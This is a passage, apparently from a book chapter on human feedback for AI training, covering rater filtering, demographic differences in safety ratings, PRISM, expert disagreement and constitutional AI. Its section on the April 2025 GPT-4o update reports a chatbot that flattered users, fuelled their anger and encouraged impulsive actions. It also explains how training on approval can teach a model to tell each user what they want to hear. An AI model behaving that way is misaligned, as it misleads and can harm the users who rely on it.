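Suppose a developer gives applicants 20 test comparisons and requires them to match the researchers on at least 75%, roughly the level that InstructGPT's researchers looked for. Fourteen of the comparisons have a clear answer, and the other six depend on contested values. An attentive applicant who gets the 14 right but disagrees with the researchers on the other six scores 70% and fails. A careless applicant who shares the researchers' values but misjudges one comparison in five scores 80% and passes. The developer will then find that its raters agree with one another, and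 may take this as a sign that the questions weren't very contentious.

DICES, a Google dataset of chatbot safety ratings, shows how hard it can be to tell careless ratings from sincere disagreement. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people to rate the same 350 conversations and later removed 19 of them for poor work. They mention raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues, who analysed these ratings together with an earlier batch, also list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a ground for suspicion. The researchers inspected the flagged raters' answers by hand before deciding whether to remove them. This is a safeguard, but the person inspecting still has to judge whether an unusual pattern is careless or sincere.

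According to the published totals before and after this step, the researchers removed 14 of the 61 men (23%) and 5 of the 62 women (8%). They removed none of the 22 Latine raters and 19 of the other 101. Nineteen people is a small number, and the men may have been less careful. But a team that recruits a balanced group and then filters it should check whether the group is still balanced. Anyone who later uses the data to study how much groups agree should know that disagreement was one of the reasons for removing people.

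Other checks depend less on a rater's opinions. Sap and colleagues used three attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. The DICES team recorded how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time. A developer could also test agreement only on items with undisputed answers.

Some researchers remove the disputed items instead of the raters. *Web(er) of Hate* reports that nine of the datasets it covers leave out items on which raters disagreed. This is defensible if the aim is a clean test of a written standard, but training data filtered this way contains no examples of the cases that divide people.

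### Groups that rate differently

Google asked people to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and their conversations make up DICES. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe for that rater. After the removals, each conversation had 104 ratings. A third of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

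A Google trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a group of five other experts checked the label. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The experts called 30% unsafe that the crowd called safe, and the crowd called 4% unsafe that the experts called safe. A single "yes" out of 16 made a rater's verdict "unsafe", so the counting rule does not explain the crowd's leniency. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, and they may have been applying policy while the crowd gave opinions. A majority vote also hides much of the disagreement among raters, because a conversation that 40 of the 104 raters find unsafe still counts as safe.

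In one conversation, the user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. Across the whole dataset, however, they found no clear effect of race by itself after controlling for other characteristics. They did find differences when they considered race and gender together. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

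Some of these combinations contain very few people. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous. Those with no more than a high school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. The paper is also inconsistent about age. According to one passage, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the discussion, younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe". DICES is therefore good evidence that groups can differ sharply over a particular conversation, but weaker evidence for any general rule about who is stricter.

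Sap and colleagues studied raters' beliefs as well as their demographics. Their 641 participants rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about free speech, the harm of hate speech, tradition and racial resentment, among other attitudes. On posts hostile to Black people, participants who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs gave lower ratings for racism (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44), while those who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ratings (0.53). Participants' race mattered less than these attitudes. Black participants rated the posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings for racism did not differ significantly.

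But participants who were more conservative or scored higher for racist beliefs were more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A single score for strictness would misdescribe these raters, who were more lenient than others on the hostile posts and stricter on the dialect posts. A developer who corrected for their leniency on the hostile posts would make their ratings of the dialect posts worse.

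Raters' politics also mattered in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about American elections, though most links between raters' backgrounds and their labels were small. The strongest was between political ideology and the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. For ideology and "conspiracy", it was only 0.06. Perhaps people with different politics can agree more easily on what a conspiracy theory looks like than on when an ordinary claim becomes speculation.

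### Predicting one person's rating

If groups differ, knowing a rater's group should probably help predict her answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 5,002 people who had judged whether online comments were toxic. They trained a model with a separate component for each rater, then added components shared by all raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters at random to groups of the same sizes.

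The real groups were no better than the random ones. Scores were out of 100 and gave equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments. For men, the model scored 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, it scored 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This test made it hard to show that demographics improve predictions, because the model had already trained on an average of about 17 ratings from each person. If a rater has often marked swearing as offensive, her age may add little information. Demographics should be more useful for a new rater with no rating history.

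Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, therefore also tested predictions for new raters. The five datasets they combined, including DICES, contain 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 to predict each rating from the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus a number identifying the rater. For raters in the training data, the four attributes improved predictions, and the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number without the attributes. For new raters, the attributes barely improved predictions over the text alone.

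Attributes helped with familiar raters but not with new ones. The researchers found that the improvement came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the dataset. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. However, four of the five datasets have between 104 and 506 raters, so few raters shared any given combination, and a larger sample might reveal patterns that the model missed.

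Simpler statistics give similar results. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that background variables explain less than 10% of the variation in ratings for many language tasks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that the demographic signal varies by task. It was weak in DICES and stronger for toxicity, politeness and doctor-patient conversations.

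In the study with 550 raters, Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to a frightened team. Ten raters judged each of 2,262 scenarios. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that showed a given trait, such as empathy, and describe these rates as consistent across groups. Raters chose the empathetic action 42% of the time whether they were in the United States, England or elsewhere. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest difference among the main groups was by age, with raters under 35 choosing it 47% of the time and older groups 41% or 42%.

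### How groups can differ and still predict little

These findings are more compatible than they seem. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people compare the duty answer with the own-life answer in the care-home case, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose the duty answer. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so a 20-point gap is strong evidence of a real difference.

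Now try to guess what one person chose. Without knowing her group, the guess is right half the time. Knowing it raises this to 60%. If each choice for the duty answer counts as 1 and each choice against it as 0, the variance in the whole population divides into a part within the groups and a part between them:

$$\underbrace{0.5 \times 0.5}_{\text{total } = \, 0.25} = \underbrace{0.6 \times 0.4}_{\text{within } = \, 0.24} + \underbrace{(0.6 - 0.5)^2}_{\text{between } = \, 0.01}$$

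The difference between the groups accounts for 4% of the variance, and differences among people in the same group account for the other 96%. Some of that 96% is lasting disagreement, and some comes from people answering inconsistently from one day to the next.

Even on the lynching conversation, raters of the same race often disagreed. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be right for 32 of the 48 raters, or 67%, compared with 52% for guessing "unsafe" for everyone. Knowing a rater's race therefore improves the guess, but a developer who assumed that each rater held her group's typical view would be wrong about a third of them. Inferring what an individual thinks from her group's average is called the ecological fallacy, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, warns against it for this reason.

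The mix of raters still matters. In the care-home example, a developer who hires only from the first group gets a 60/40 split for the duty answer, and one who hires only from the second gets 60/40 against it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two reward models will score opposite answers higher, each by about 0.41. A characteristic that explains 4% of the variance in individual choices can therefore determine which answer the reward model scores higher.

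Averages can also hide differences, and this is the main weakness of the consistency that Taubenfeld and colleagues report. Suppose that 70% of women and 30% of men choose the empathetic action in one scenario, and the figures are reversed in another. Both groups then average 50% support, though they disagreed strongly both times. The reported rates average over hundreds of scenarios, and ten raters per scenario are too few to compare groups on any single one. The study does show that no large group in its mostly American and English pool leaned heavily towards or away from a trait in general.

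The type of content also matters. Orlikowski and colleagues note that their 2023 data used a broad notion of toxicity, and they expect raters' demographic groups to matter more when the text is about those groups. A rater's race or religion is more likely to affect how they rate a joke about lynching than how they rate the politeness of an email.

Balancing raters by age, sex and race is a reasonable start for a developer who wants to cover the range of opinion on contested values, but it is not enough, because attitudes can predict ratings much better. In the study by Sap and colleagues, scores on the scale of racist beliefs account for about a third of the variance in how racist people found the hostile posts (the correlation squared), while gender accounts for about 3%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of attitudes, because a question about racism and a rating of racism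 partly measure the same thing. Still, a developer who needs raters with different views on the care-home question would do better to ask them whether children owe their parents care than to infer their views from their ages.

### PRISM

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, is the fullest attempt so far to link chatbot ratings to the people who gave them. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. They included samples of about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The match was imperfect, and the researchers partly corrected for this afterwards.

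Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation continued with the model that had scored highest. The full dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers.

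Participants in the survey largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with mean importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed far more about how much it matters that a model is aligned with their values, where the mean was 54 and the standard deviation 26. Ratings spread evenly across the scale would have a standard deviation of about 29. A company's promise to align a model with its users' values would therefore matter a great deal to some people and very little to others.

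These stated preferences were only weakly related to the ratings participants gave after each conversation, when they scored how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of the best answer. Someone who had called factual accuracy essential in the survey was only slightly more likely to give it as a reason. People may still have described themselves correctly, because if all four answers are accurate, accuracy cannot be the reason for choosing one of them. The later ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. Kirk and colleagues mention the conversations, the models and the design of the task as possible causes, without choosing among them. A developer who trains only on choices would probably get a somewhat different model from one who trains only on survey answers.

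Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But people from different backgrounds also asked the same things. One cluster of messages, all asking whether God exists, included messages from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

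The ranking of the models depended on who was asked and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and less well on unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

Some of the changes in ranking between regions may be noise, since Kirk and colleagues also show that with random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models can come first. Most regions outside the United States and Britain are represented by a few countries, and within those countries by English speakers on Prolific. The rankings themselves have no current use, because all of the models are obsolete and the researchers limited answers to about 50 words.

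### Choosing a model for everyone

The PRISM experiment that bears most directly on who should rate answers tested how well a small group can choose a model for everyone else. PRISM repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from its American sample and treated the model that each group scored highest on average as that group's choice. It then calculated how well the choice suited the whole sample, and how well it suited people who were not male, people who were not White and people under 45. It also drew groups of 100 that were all male, all White or all 45 and over, and repeated the exercise with its British sample.

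Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. For instance, a group of 100 American men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than a representative group of 100 did.

A group of 100 White people chose slightly better than 100 representative people when judged by the average score across the whole American sample, but worse when judged by the scores of non-White participants. White people are a majority of the sample, so their higher scores can raise the average even when non-White participants' scores fall, and a developer who reports only the average would see an improvement.

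Kirk and colleagues also calculated that Americans would choose the most popular model 45% of the time if it appeared beside three others picked at random. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone's preferences.

That conclusion is probably true, but the 45% is weaker support for it than it looks. With four answers on the screen, choosing blindly would give each model 25%. Extend the Bradley–Terry formula to four answers and suppose that everyone has exactly the same tastes. The best model has a score 0.9 above each of the other three, which means that it wins 71% of direct contests. Its chance of coming first is

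$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + 3} \approx 0.45$$

So chance variation in which model writes the best answer could produce the same figure even if people agreed about values. A person whose first choice was another model may also have liked the winner nearly as much. Preferences still differed among people who had asked the same question, which is stronger evidence that people want different things.

### What users reward

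PRISM's participants wrote their own questions because they were paid to, whereas users of a product have a real reason to ask. The daughter in the care-home case knows her mother, her marriage and her bank balance, so she can tell whether an answer deals with her situation. A crowd worker who has only read a paragraph about her can't. User ratings also cost the developer almost nothing and arrive in large numbers.

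User feedback comes in two main forms. In a chat product, a user can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. On public comparison sites such as Arena, visitors vote between two models' answers. In both cases, people choose whether to take part. Kirk and colleagues describe the users of such sites, as of early 2024, as narrow communities who mostly brought coding and other practical tasks. When they applied their own ranking method to Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models did much better on Arena than in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did worse. They suggest the topics, the people and the incentives as possible reasons, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

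Another problem with thumbs ratings is that most users never give one. Suppose 1,000 users see a balanced answer, which mildly pleases 800 and annoys 200, and another 1,000 see a flattering answer, which delights 600 and annoys 400. If 1% of the mildly pleased, 4% of the delighted and 2% of the annoyed users give a rating, the balanced answer gets 8 thumbs up and 4 down, and the flattering answer gets 24 up and 8 down. The flattering answer gets a higher share of thumbs up (75% against 67%), although fewer users liked it.

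A thumbs-up also reflects how an answer feels at the time. The daughter will rate the answer tonight, but she won't know for six months whether the advice was any good. The rating also leaves out her mother, who has the most at stake.

On contested values, user ratings are likely to push a model towards agreeing with whoever is asking. Suppose that of 100 users who ask about a parent's care, 70 lean towards keeping the parent at home and 30 towards a care home. If the model can guess a user's leaning from the wording of the question, it can praise duty to the 70 and self-care to the 30, and get more approval than any single answer would. Training on that approval would teach the model to work out what each user wants to hear. Crowd workers can be flattered too, but a worker rating someone else's conversation has less reason to enjoy hearing that the user is right.

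### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of this risk is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

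According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it decided to launch the update because of the positive results.

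OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its early assessment is that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It saw memory make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither post reports a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs data, which would be needed to isolate that data's effect.

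OpenAI did not establish that training on thumbs-up data makes a model sycophantic, though people often cite the episode as proof. The episode is stronger evidence that a developer who trains on users' approval can't rely on more of the same approval to show that the training went well. Users in the A/B tests approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. The warning came from a few expert testers, who had no numbers to support their impression. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B tests looked good.

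## Experts, developers and the rules they write

The testers who thought GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off had experience that most users lack, which might lead a developer to conclude that experts should judge answers on contested values. Whether experts would judge them better depends on what they are expert in. In the care-home case, a geriatrician can estimate how likely the mother is to fall again. A social worker knows professional norms, such as the duty to find out whether the mother can still decide for herself before anyone decides for her. A moral philosopher has neither kind of knowledge, but may be better at noticing that an argument for moving the mother would also justify moving someone who was perfectly well.

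Factual knowledge can settle disputes that only seem to be about values, as when two raters have different ideas of the mother's condition. It can't settle how much risk of a fall the daughter should accept so that her mother can stay at home.

Professional norms go further, because a profession has already taken a position on some questions of value. Doctors in many countries accept that a competent adult may refuse help that would make her safer. But professions developed these norms for their own work. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, point out that guidelines for assessing mental health assume a clinician who looks after a patient over time and don't translate directly to rating a single reply from a chatbot. A doctor's duty is also to her patient. The chatbot's user is the daughter, but her mother is the one who needs care,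 and a doctor's norms don't settle how a chatbot should weigh one against the other.

### The dispute over moral experts

Skill in moral reasoning is the most disputed of these kinds of expertise. In *Moral experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer challenged C. D. Broad's view that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business" of moral philosophers (recalled in Singer, 2024). *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) still lists the idea that philosophers should have little or nothing to do with the public's moral beliefs as one of three families of answers to the question in its title.

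In a piece reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, Singer argues that reaching a moral conclusion is hard. A person has to gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias. Singer mentions his own desire to eat meat as a possible source of bias when he thinks about animals. Someone who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should therefore reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone with neither the training nor the time.

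David Archard's main argument, in a 2011 reply in *Bioethics*, was that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by. A philosopher who tests a theory against widely shared judgements cannot then claim a better source of moral knowledge than the people who share them. This argument does not rely on the familiar point that philosophers disagree with one another. Archard allowed that philosophers may be better at developing shared judgements into a system, but he thought people still should not defer to them, because deference would conflict with personal autonomy and democracy.

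Singer and Archard disagree less than they seem to, because Singer's argument is about who is more likely to be right, while Archard's final point is about who should decide. In Coyne's terms, Singer gives a developer a reason to treat a philosopher's judgement as evidence, but he does not show that philosophers have the authority to choose a chatbot's values for everyone else.

A developer who accepts Singer's argument still has to identify the experts. A weather forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather, but there is no agreed list of correct answers about ageing parents. A doctorate in philosophy may also be the wrong qualification to look for. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) think the debate has stalled because of how people understand expertise. They base their own account on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put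 into words. On an account like this, a nurse who has helped fifty families through the same decision might have a good claim to expertise.

### Testing philosophers

Researchers can test whether irrelevant details affect philosophers' moral judgements, even though they can't test whether those judgements are right. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to three groups. These were professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, according to an early account of the project, *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments* (2011). The order changed all three groups' judgements by similar amounts.

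The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or may not have specialized in these dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes a second experiment, designed to test expertise under the most favorable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, somebody diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, somebody shoves a hiker into its path. A third version, Drop, replaces the shove with a lever that opens a trapdoor.

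On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When they saw Switch first, 24% rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 45% when they saw Push first. Philosophers were not significantly less affected than non-philosophers. Among philosophers who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two dilemmas equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was bigger than among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

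The researchers also tested whether wording affected people's choices. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, so both save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others how many would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% did when they read about people dying. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

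Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They spent about twice as long on the trolley problems as the other participants, but order and wording affected their answers just as much.

Some people doubt that these responses are mistakes, because a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe programme look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have the same effect wherever the phrase appears, but answers moved closer to an even split when participants had just read a similar case with the opposite wording.

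A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a possible advantage for philosophers. It tested five effects of this kind on moral philosophers and laypeople. In a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman. The effect on philosophers was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. Across all five stories, the effects on the two groups did not differ significantly. One of the researchers also conceded in a discussion of the study that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects.

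These experiments do not refute Singer, who claimed that training helps someone with ample time and information. The participants had a few sentences and a minute or two. But rating is much more like the experiments than like the situation Singer described. A philosopher who judges two hundred chatbot answers in an afternoon sees them in an order and a wording that somebody else chose. The evidence gives a developer little reason to pay philosophers to do this. It leaves open whether philosophers would be useful for writing the rules that raters apply, since they could work slowly and revise the rules after criticism.

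### How far clinicians agree

Developers turn to clinicians more often than to philosophers. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI update ChatGPT, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated answers from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers on serious mental health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Clinicians who judged whether an answer was desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

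The meaning of this figure depends on how many answers the clinicians called desirable. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers. If each calls half of the answers desirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance, is 0.48. If each calls 80% of them desirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa is only 0.19. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but does not report the share of answers called desirable.

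In HealthBench, an OpenAI dataset for testing medical answers, physicians judged whether answers met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each case was a single criterion applied to a single answer, and nearly all cases had just two judges. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

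They then divided up the variance in the judgements. Differences in doctors' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of it, differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. The 2.4% measures only how often doctors say yes in general, so they may still have different values. A doctor who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about hedging could have the same average as one with the opposite priorities. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for such differences, these accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criteria. The case-specific part didn't change.

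A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors seem to agree on whether an answer handles an open medical question well, but they agree less often on how to judge advice to a patient they know too little about. Even so, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

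Some of the rest may be inconsistency, but no physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists

HealthBench's criteria are narrow. Jafari and colleagues asked for broader judgements and found much less agreement. They had four models write 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use. After a 90-minute session on how to use the rating scales, three psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and how clearly the reply stated the limits of what an AI can do.

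The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

This is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from differences between the replies. By the convention the researchers used, anything below 0.40 is poor. The figures for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087, for boundaries and disclaimers, to 0.295, for active listening. The total variance includes differences between raters, so a psychiatrist who marks everything a point lower than her colleagues reduces the figure even if she ranks the replies exactly as they do.

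Much of the disagreement about boundaries comes from a difference in strictness. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, Expert C said she gave a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues stress that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but that is only slightly above C's overall rate of 92%. They also say that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low, and they cite a negative reliability figure. A difference in overall strictness would produce the same figure even if the psychiatrists did not rank the replies in opposite ways.

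The interviews are better evidence that the psychiatrists belong to different schools of practice. Expert A asks first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worries about replies so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. Expert C wants replies to take account of the user's culture. All three approaches are recognisable in psychiatry. But the study has only one psychiatrist for each, so nobody can tell whether her approach comes from her school, her temperament, or her view of whether AI should offer this kind of support at all.

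Jafari and colleagues say disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but by their own figures it was slightly greater for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The average deviation for suicidal thoughts was 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder, a modest gap on a five-point scale. They also describe a 5 on the harm scale as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether Expert C found the replies the most dangerous or the safest.

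How much experts agree seems to depend on the quality they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts rated 60 answers. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much an answer soothed the user and 0.40 for how much it endorsed what the user had said. With only 60 answers, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, it is easier to see that an answer is comforting than to decide whether it has gone from sympathizing with the user to agreeing with them.

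### What averaging does

When experts disagree, the usual response is to average their scores. This works well if the disagreement comes from error. Suppose a reply deserves a 4 and each psychiatrist's score is off by about one point, in either direction and independently of the others. The average of four psychiatrists' scores will typically be off by only half a point, and adding more psychiatrists will reduce the error further.

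If psychiatrists disagree because they belong to different schools, adding more of them won't help in this way. Suppose one school would give a reply a 5 and the other a 2. A panel with 70% from the first school will average 4.1, and a panel with 30% will average 2.9. The average depends on which psychiatrists the developer hired, and nobody on either panel thinks it is the right score.

Differences in strictness alone do no harm if the developer only needs a ranking. If Expert A gives two replies a 4 and a 5, and Expert C gives them a 2 and a 3, both prefer the second reply, and so does the average. Averaging can cause problems when the experts disagree about which reply is better. Suppose a warm reply has no disclaimer and a cooler one has an explicit disclaimer. Expert A gives them a 5 and a 4, and Expert C gives them a 2 and a 4. The psychiatrists are split, but the cooler reply wins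 by 4 to 3.5 because Expert C scored the replies two points apart and Expert A only one.

Missing information needs a different remedy. Expert B told the researchers that she has to imagine who is receiving a reply, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. Averaging their scores won't produce good advice for either imagined recipient. The developer can add the missing facts to the prompt, or reward answers that ask for them.

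Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would have led the psychiatrists to agree, because one of them would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. That may be true of their beliefs, but it is less convincing for their ratings. If the rubric had included the rule "give a 4 or 5 only if the reply states that it comes from an AI", their scores for boundaries would probably have agreed closely, since Expert A could apply the rule while thinking it wrong. The psychiatrists would still disagree about values, but whoever wrote the rubric would have decided what the model learns.

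### The developer as a source of values

Accounts of human feedback usually mention crowd workers or clinicians but not developers. The review by Kirk and colleagues describes researchers who contributed to their own projects by writing example prompts, choosing topics and opening questions, inventing ethical scenarios, building benchmarks and evaluating the results. Even researchers who left all the rating to others could influence the ratings by writing the guidelines.

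In its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI first maps the harms it wants to prevent and measures them, then has outside experts, including clinicians, review its definitions and policies. It writes detailed guides to ideal and undesirable behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and uses them to train the model and track its performance. The clinicians could object to a definition, and presumably some did. But OpenAI decided which problems to work on, wrote the guides that the clinicians reviewed, and had to choose what to do when they disagreed.

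Some of these choices concern contested values. One taxonomy separates healthy use of ChatGPT from emotional reliance, which includes signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In OpenAI's example, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. Most people would probably approve of that reply, but clinicians may disagree about a woman in a care home who talks to a chatbot every evening, now that her friends have died and her daughter visits only on Sundays. One may see a reason to encourage her to join the lunch club, while another may think she is entitled to the company she enjoys. Training in psychiatry or software engineering doesn't settle which of them is right.

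### From a written rule to a label

A developer who has written a standard can train people to apply it, which is called prescriptive annotation, or have a model apply it. The second method goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). The researchers themselves wrote the constitution, a list of principles, and AI feedback put it into practice during training, as Kirk and colleagues summarise it.

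The method had two stages. In the first, a model answered requests that were likely to produce harmful replies. The researchers then prompted it to criticise each reply using one of the principles and to rewrite it, and they trained the model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chose between them using a principle drawn at random from the list. These choices replaced human raters' judgements about harm, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

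The judge's output is a probability for each answer, and the reward model can train on this number directly. Suppose that the principle is "Choose the answer that respects people's right to decide for themselves", and that the judge gives the balancing answer a probability of 0.9 against the duty answer. The best-fitting gap in the Bradley–Terry model is

$$r_{\text{balance}} - r_{\text{duty}} = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

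The gap would be the same if 90 out of 100 raters had chosen the balancing answer. But the 0.9 reflects one model's confidence about how one sentence applies to two answers, not the share of people who would agree. The developer can also change it. When Anthropic's researchers had the judge reason step by step before choosing, it became overconfident, and they got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. A limit of 0.6 reduces the gap to about 0.4.

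Both companies now publish much longer standards. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had revised its standard, the Model Spec, to state more explicitly that the model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude that explains the reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic said Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

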